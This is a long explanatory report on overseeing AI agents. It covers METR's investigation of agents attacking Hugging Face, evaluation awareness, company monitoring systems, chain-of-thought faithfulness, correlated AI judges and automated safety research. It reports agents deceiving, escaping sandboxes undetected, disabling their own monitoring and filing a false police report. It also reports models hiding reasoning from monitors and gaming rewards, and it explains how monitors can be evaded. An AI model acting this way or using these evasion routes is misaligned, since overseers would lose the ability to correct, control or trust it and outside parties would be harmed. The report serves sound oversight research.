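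The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR tried to check their work, but the pages were hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to rely substantially on the AI readers' judgment. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it has not found.

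METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second AI reader review the case, but it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

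METR found no sign that either reader was lying, but it isn't confident it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that reading about agents working together would encourage its own agents to cover for them.

Even simple counts depended on how METR defined the behaviour. An AI classifier identified at least 20% of agents as interested in tampering with their own records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering. An auditor who applied either definition correctly could still mislead a reader who had the other one in mind.

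Some checks did not depend on the AI readers' judgement in the same way. To test whether the records were complete, for example, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. It concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is evidence that little was missing, but it does not support the AI readers' accounts of what the agents were thinking.

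METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, so the choice was between a partly unreliable account and a much less complete one.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Transcripts from tests can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved far worse when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

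"Metagaming" is a broader term for reasoning about how a task is scored, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. OpenAI found that metagaming increased as the company trained o3 and newer models to be more capable. This suggests that ordinary training can encourage models to think about their overseers, even if developers don't teach them to.

OpenAI's December account reports that models that metagame a lot obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. A model might ignore a warning if it thinks the test is about getting past obstacles, but obey the same warning when a real customer's files are at risk. Test results can therefore understate as well as overstate how well models behave in real use. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that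 did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

Auditors mainly respond by making their tests more realistic. Anthropic distinguishes clues that come from the task, such as unusual access to secrets, from clues that come from a clumsy setting, such as an implausible user. Auditors can't remove the first kind without removing the temptation they want to study. To reduce the second kind, Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds with more background detail. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic.

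On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so with both in use, a model that had mentioned being tested in 20% of transcripts would typically still do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic could count only cases where the model said it was being tested. It expects unstated awareness to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

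Most models misbehaved about as often in the more realistic scenarios as before. That could mean awareness of being tested had not affected their behaviour much, or that they still recognised the tests without saying so. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic doesn't think they had become safer. The more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity for misbehaviour among ordinary details, and some models missed it.

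Audits can also borrow parts of the real setting. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real use. The "realism win rate", which is higher when audit transcripts are harder to tell apart from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further and tests a model inside the actual software that runs it as a coding agent, such as Claude Code.

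OpenAI has also removed identifying details from real conversations and had models continue them from the same point. When the model is an agent, another AI system has to simulate its tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that it is being tested. More capable models are better at detecting such signs, so they may recognize test scenarios that earlier models did not.

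Redwood Research argues that making audits realistic may not be enough. If a model can often detect an audit and can hide its aims without revealing this in its reasoning, we should expect the audit to find nothing even if the model is seriously misaligned. Redwood suggests measuring those abilities directly, starting with how well a model can detect tests. A clean audit would be stronger evidence of alignment if the model were bad at this.

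Auditors can also practise on models in which other researchers have planted hidden faults. Redwood reports that in one recent such exercise, the auditors failed to identify the altered model.

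## Monitoring AI agents while they work

A monitor has to detect trouble while someone can still limit the damage. It differs from an audit, which can find a fault before a company releases a model, and from an investigation, which can explain an attack after it is over. Developers have to decide what the monitor reads, when it acts, how capable it is, how much activity it covers and who responds to its alarms.

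### Choices in setting up a monitor

The most concrete evidence is the commands the agent runs and the results it gets back. But harmful and harmless actions can look alike. An agent that deletes a folder might be tidying up or destroying evidence, and its chain of thought may show which.

A monitor can also use activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates as it processes text. Developers train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in them. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. This takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. However, a probe produces only a score, so another method is needed to work out what the agent did.

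The next choice is whether to block an action or review it later. Under Google DeepMind's approach, described in *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), delayed review is enough for low-risk, reversible actions, while major cyberattacks call for real-time blocking. Blocking slows ordinary work. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and waits three seconds for each check, it loses 100 minutes. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor would also wrongly stop it about 20 times. After the incidents of summer 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

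A monitor less capable than the agent is usually cheaper, and developers may have more reason to trust it. But it may not understand what the agent is doing. A monitor built from the same model as the agent will understand more, but may have the same blind spots.

Google DeepMind measures its monitoring by coverage (the share of activity that the monitors see), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that they catch) and time to response. As a rough guide, the chance of stopping a harmful act is

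coverage × recall × the chance that a response comes in time.

Suppose monitors cover 90% of activity and flag 80% of the harmful acts within it, but people respond in time to only half of the alerts. The chance of stopping a given harmful act is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Perfect detection would raise it to 45%, while always responding in time would double it to 72%. The chance could be much lower than 36% if agents misbehave more often when they aren't monitored.

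### OpenAI's four layers

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents, built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests for which the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so more accurate monitors would not have helped.

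OpenAI published an account of a much larger system on October 29. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes four layers, which use more computing power as a case becomes more suspicious:

1. Activation probes look for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of many false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
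3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

One kind of investigating agent looks for security problems that need intervention, and the other looks for behaviour that alignment researchers would want to study.

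OpenAI does not yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This check is useful but slow to catch rare faults. Misbehaviour that the probes always miss would have to happen 59 times for the sample to have a 95% chance of including it (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Activity from the most advanced training runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For this work, the reviewer runs each time an agent finishes a turn or condenses its history to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

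OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It has less capacity to respond to what the monitors find. The most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, but only those from frontier training can wake someone at night. Other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex use because of too many false alarms. When misbehaviour is rare, a large majority of an auditor's flags can be wrong, so more monitoring without more reviewers would not solve this. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

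A version of the system also monitors customers' use of tools with the models OpenAI considers most dangerous in cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff.

### The replay and the September escape

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In July, the company had taken several days to notice what its agents had done.

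The replay is evidence that the system can recognise this kind of attack. But the figures come from OpenAI, no outsider has published a check of them, and the company designed the system knowing what had happened. A replay can't show how quickly a person would have understood the alert, or whether the agents would have acted differently with the monitors running. To judge the result, we would also need to know how many harmless sessions trigger the same alarm.

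In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

These figures also come from OpenAI, and one quick detection is little evidence of how many escapes the monitors would miss. In March, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure what share of real misbehaviour its monitor missed, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Its October account doesn't include detection rates either. OpenAI tests its monitors on past incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models,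 Terra and Luna, but part of that advantage came from instructions OpenAI had written to suit Sol.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in the version of the system in place before the expansion. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them, but the reviewers have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

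Some agents can also alter the software that monitors them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents doing internal coding work had weakened its monitoring, and it had no "satisfying explanation" for this.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal AI use after the work is done, using monitors less capable than the models they watch. Diario TI's (2026) comparison of the three companies draws on Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the period up to July 15. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use is visible to its monitors, but gives no percentages.

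The company checks some activity only by sampling 0.2% of it, including the activity in which the breaches during its cybersecurity tests happened. At that rate, a fault would have to occur about 1,500 times for a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. OpenAI samples 5% as a second check on activity its probes have already examined, so the gap between the companies' monitoring of such activity is wider than the two percentages suggest.

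Reviewing an agent's actions too late can matter as much as reviewing too few of them. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company didn't discover it until September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents some of this harm without relying on a monitor to detect it.

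Google DeepMind's plan treats an AI agent as a company might treat a potentially disloyal employee. Shah and Flynn compare this to a driving instructor who trusts the student but can brake using a second set of controls. An agent earns more permissions through its behaviour. The plan calls for stronger detection as models get better at evading it, and faster intervention as they become able to do more harm.

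A prototype monitor has reviewed a million completed tasks by coding agents and sent its findings to people. Google DeepMind used lessons from this work to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The live monitor can respond to problems such as accidental deletion of data. Most of the events the prototype flagged came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to complete it. This is reassuring about the agents' aims, but overeager agents can still do serious damage, and the finding doesn't show how many hostile acts the prototype missed.

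| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When monitors check | At intervals during the work | Afterwards, from transcripts | Afterwards in the coding prototype; live for Gemini Spark |
| What they cover | All training runs, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Most high-risk internal use; some activity only at 0.2% | A million coding tasks reviewed |
| Human response | Within minutes for frontier training; working hours or no alerts elsewhere | Days late, according to METR | People review escalated findings |
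| Published outside review | METR and Redwood Research | METR | None that Diario TI could find |

The companies describe their systems in different ways and at different times, so this comparison can't show whose monitoring works best. Anthropic's entries describe the system Anthropic had before it responded to the summer's incidents, while OpenAI's describe the system it built afterwards.

### Why METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low

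Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its review of that part of the report on October 20. According to Diario TI, METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. METR pointed to areas with reduced coverage, weaknesses that made monitoring easy to disable, and the delay in human review.

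A weak model might be unable to cause a catastrophe even without monitoring, and the same monitoring would be much less reassuring for a model that could cause one. METR's conclusion is therefore little evidence that monitoring already controls dangerous AI, and a low rating for today's models doesn't automatically apply to later ones. METR had also spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found weaknesses, at least one of which Anthropic fixed within a day.

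### What written reasoning adds

All three companies rely heavily on reading the chain of thought. An agent on a long task often has to write down intermediate results and plans to keep track of them. If a harmful plan needs that much thought, some of it should appear in the text. Written reasoning can also reveal a problem before the agent acts, and METR's tests with labelled transcripts showed that it helps distinguish deliberate failure from an honest mistake.

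But a model can use information without mentioning it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes both experiments.

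In a reply, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that a hint can shape a model's written steps even when the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The written steps may therefore contain more useful evidence than the 25% figure suggests, though a monitor would have to find it without knowing about the hint.

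Showing a monitor the agent's written reasoning can make it catch less. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. METR found a similar effect in an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A monitor flagged about half of the actions when it didn't see the reasoning, but only about 1% when it did.

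In the AISI test, an agent's explanation for its conduct may have persuaded the monitor, much as the AI readers in METR's Hugging Face investigation adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied. But OpenAI published the result without explaining the decline or giving the number of records, and AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. For a time, OpenAI had asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

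The company could run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and investigate if either review raises a flag. On the AISI records, the two reviews together would have missed at most 19% of the violations. Other experiments have also found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not. However, the company would have to deal with false alarms from both reviews.

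### Training a model to look innocent

Penalising a model whenever its chain of thought reveals misconduct is risky, because the model can avoid the penalty by no longer writing about what it is doing instead of behaving better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating on a task earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. Developers then deduct a point whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating with open reasoning but only 20% of cheating with innocent-looking reasoning, the average rewards are:

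| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheating with open reasoning | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| An honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Cheating with innocent-looking reasoning | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Training would favour the third behaviour. The monitor would raise fewer flags, and the developers might conclude that the model had become more honest. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

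OpenAI has observed models learning to hide misconduct when trained against a monitor. When its monitors flag a training example, it therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. Anthropic likewise says it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for reward hacking. This avoids teaching models to hide misconduct, but a model that cheats successfully keeps its reward unless the developers fix the task or the scoring.

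Companies can also put training pressure on chains of thought by accident. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discusses a case in which OpenAI mistakenly scored chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The review argues that companies need ways to catch such mistakes before they affect several frontier models. Even without a direct penalty, a company that kept changing its training until its monitor stopped raising flags might select for models that only looked better.

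Developers have reasons to train the reasoning anyway. The Frontier Model Forum notes that rewarding good reasoning steps has been proposed as a safety method, and that its benefits might outweigh the loss of monitorability. Developers may also have to give up a small gain in capability to keep the reasoning readable, which is harder to do if a rival might not do the same.

### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

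*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might deteriorate. Jordan Taylor, one of the AISI researchers who wrote it, said that in his personal view oversight was "pretty decent" at the time, because people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad. He also thought that conditions then might be unusually easy.

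AISI's December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), was more worrying. It reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these weakening properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without doing so, a monitor that relies on written reasoning can't check how the model reached its answer.

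AISI measured how well models solve mathematics problems without written working, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model itself may take far less time.

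The increase has probably widened the range of harmful acts simple enough for GPT-6 Astra to carry out without a written plan. But it does not mean that the model can secretly plan anything a person could plan in 40 minutes. Mathematics problems are self-contained, while an attack on a company involves unexpected obstacles and may last for days. Agents still have good reason to write things down during work that long.

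Models have also gained more control over their written reasoning. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that in an earlier OpenAI-led study, 13 models followed instructions to alter their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These tests measure what models can do when asked, and AISI has published no estimate of how often models alter their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI also found that even recent models struggle to sustain this control over tens of thousands of words.

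A model can be both better behaved and harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could reflect better behavior, but it is weaker evidence of that than it would have been for an older model, because a monitor that misses more misbehavior also raises fewer flags.

A monitor that reads only an agent's actions can miss escapes. AISI asked models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched only what they did. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual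 safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that strong isolation makes escapes easier to detect as well as harder to carry out.

If models reveal less in writing, companies will have to rely more on probes and other ways of examining a network's internals. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems in which probes that use little compute pass suspicious conversations to a larger model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that both systems target people who misuse AI, and neither addresses whether reinforcement learning could teach a misaligned model to evade the probes.

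## Deciding how far AI overseers can be trusted

An AI overseer can make mistakes or have aims that nobody intended, so it needs oversight too. If another AI system provides that oversight, that system needs an overseer of its own, and so on. More layers may catch more errors, but they can't by themselves give people a reason to trust the whole chain.

The same problem arises when each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a plan in which each generation of agents provides evidence that the next is safe, and people do less of the work each time. The plan works only if the first generation has no hidden aims, which people have to establish without relying on what it tells them. If a later generation is wrongly judged safe, an unsafe system will help assess its successor.

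Developers could end the chain of overseers with a weaker AI that they understand better, with an AI system that has no aims of its own, or with people. How far an overseer can be trusted depends largely on whether it fails in the same cases as the system it checks.

### Why two overseers may be little better than one

Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of harmful acts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same act 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same acts, the figure is 10% and the second overseer adds nothing. In general, both miss a share of

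*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is each overseer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper used a more detailed version of this measure to compare 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

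Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Across six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

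Larger panels run into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

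Voting does little to fix this. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. This is a reason to have people look into disagreements between AI overseers instead of letting the majority decide.

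### Judges that favour models like themselves

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models tended to rate their own writing above text that people considered equally good. Training a model to recognise its own writing more reliably also made it favour that writing more.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

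This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that has learned a false claim will mark it as correct when it appears in another model's answer. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the answer in a neutral style would not prevent that error.

### Using a weaker overseer

Developers can test a weaker model more thoroughly than a stronger one, and the weaker model is less able to carry out a complicated deception. In 2023 Redwood Research proposed an approach called AI control, in which a weaker, trusted model scores a stronger model's work and people review whatever looks most suspicious. Developers test these safeguards by having the stronger model try to get harmful work past them. They can then learn how well the safeguards would work if the stronger model were misaligned, without first establishing whether it is.

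A weaker overseer may also make different mistakes from a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of much smaller open models. The table uses their figures to estimate the results of pairing a frontier judge that is wrong 8% of the time with a second judge and having a person settle every disagreement. The small model is wrong 34% of the time.

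| Second judge | Both judges wrong, so nobody notices | Judges disagree, so a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| A small open model | 3.6% | 35% |
| A frontier model with independent errors (hypothetical) | 0.6% | 15% |

The small model leaves fewer unnoticed errors than a second frontier model, even though it is wrong about a third of the time. But people have to settle more than five times as many disagreements, and the calculation assumes that they always get them right. The calculation also covers only ordinary mistakes. A deceptive agent could learn which harmful acts the weaker model doesn't understand, and tests of weak judges suggest that this problem grows with the gap in ability.

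### An overseer without aims

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

Such a system could serve as a guardrail for an agent. The agent would propose an action, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes a specified kind of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. A guardrail with no aims would have no reason to protect itself or to help an agent deceive people.

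The guardrail could still be wrong. If developers trained it on much the same text as the agent, the two might make the same mistakes. It would also have to accurately predict the results of the agent's plans, and people would have to specify the harms and choose the limit. A limit that sounds strict may be too loose for an agent that acts often. If each action has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 actions have about a 10% chance of causing at least one, so the guardrail would need to assess whole plans as well as single steps.

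It is also hard to confirm that the system has no aims, since developers can't yet read them from a model's weights. Someone could turn an accurate predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The 2025 proposal offers a promising direction, but it was a research plan rather than a tested system, so developers can't rely on it for oversight today.

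### Handing safety research to AI

If AI research speeds up, safety research done only by people may fall behind, so supporters of automation want AI systems to do much of the safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and a tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

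Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent would propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that did nothing for one benchmark scored zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

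For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehaviour in most of the audits the researchers ran with Petri.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so chance is more likely to have inflated it.

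Another result relevant to the regress is that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, at least for faults that an audit can measure. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, this raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%, while the version that Anthropic released scored 72%. However, the agents were trying to raise the same audit score that the researchers reported, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

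Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting unchanged work to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and made the final decision about suspected cheating, so the count could leave out cheating that the model doesn't recognise. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to research without clear measures of success. When agents worked to improve a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to others.

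### Would the AI already have to be trustworthy?

The August study partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Nobody had to trust the agents' motives, because people chose the benchmarks and a separate program did the scoring. But reducing a known fault in a small model is far easier than making a superintelligence safe, which no benchmark measures.

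Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think automated safety research could end in disaster even if the agents doing it have no hidden aims. Researchers have to judge what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test, and people are often bad at this. Agents trained on human approval are rewarded for errors that look convincing. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and they can produce more research than people have time to check.

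Combining the results is another problem. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. The overall verdict could therefore be far too confident even if the researchers were careful and honest about the uncertainty in each study. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods don't yet solve this, because they break a question into parts without a good way to recombine uncertain, related answers.

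Physicists once believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", and they corrected the mistake through further experiments and a better theory. Safety researchers would have no chance to correct their own mistakes if the first serious failure were final.

Irving, one of the paper's four authors, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, yet he thinks AI systems will have to help people supervise AI. These views are compatible because, if people can't judge the most important research unaided, refusing AI's help would leave them relying on judgement they know to be poor. That makes better oversight methods urgent, but it isn't evidence that they will work.

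Researchers can test how far to trust agents by giving them the records of a finished research project too recent to be in their training data, and checking whether they reach the right conclusions. In another test that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, one group of agents hides errors in a collection of papers, and people try to find the errors with the help of other agents. Until such tests go well, the evidence supports letting AI search for fixes to faults that people can measure, but not letting it decide whether a much more capable model is safe.

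### Can good AI defend people against bad AI?

LeCun expects people to use good AI systems to stop bad ones. In his 2019 debate with Russell, he argued that a machine built only to disable a dangerous AI would defeat it if both had the same computing resources, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person.

Specialisation can be an advantage, and defenders often have others. A software company can use AI to search its own code and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. It also controls who can use its systems and can restore lost data from backups. Defence is strongest when people can prepare, make repairs quickly and survive successful attacks.

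It is weaker when repairs are slow or a single failure is irreversible. For example, a pandemic would keep spreading while people tested, manufactured and distributed a vaccine. It is also weaker when there are many attempts, because a defence that stops 99% of attacks has only about a 5% chance of stopping all of 300 independent attacks. On average, three would succeed. A company might tolerate three thefts of data, but one engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

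LeCun's argument also depends on the defenders being good. If attackers and defenders run on similar models, a flaw that leads the attackers to attack could also lead the defenders to ignore the attack or join it. The conduct of the agents that attacked Hugging Face doesn't show how AI defenders would behave, because those agents were taking a hacking test, not guarding a network. People would still need evidence about the defenders' aims, which brings back the regress.

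### Checking that people still understand the work

People can end the regress only if they understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, so they may be giving a similar amount of attention to far more code.

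Comprehension audits, proposed in October 2026, test whether researchers understand their own work, rather than testing models. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research, study it without telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For every important part of the design, code and research process, at least one of them has to show a thorough understanding. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field can yet do that reliably.

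A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. If a team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the team's work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

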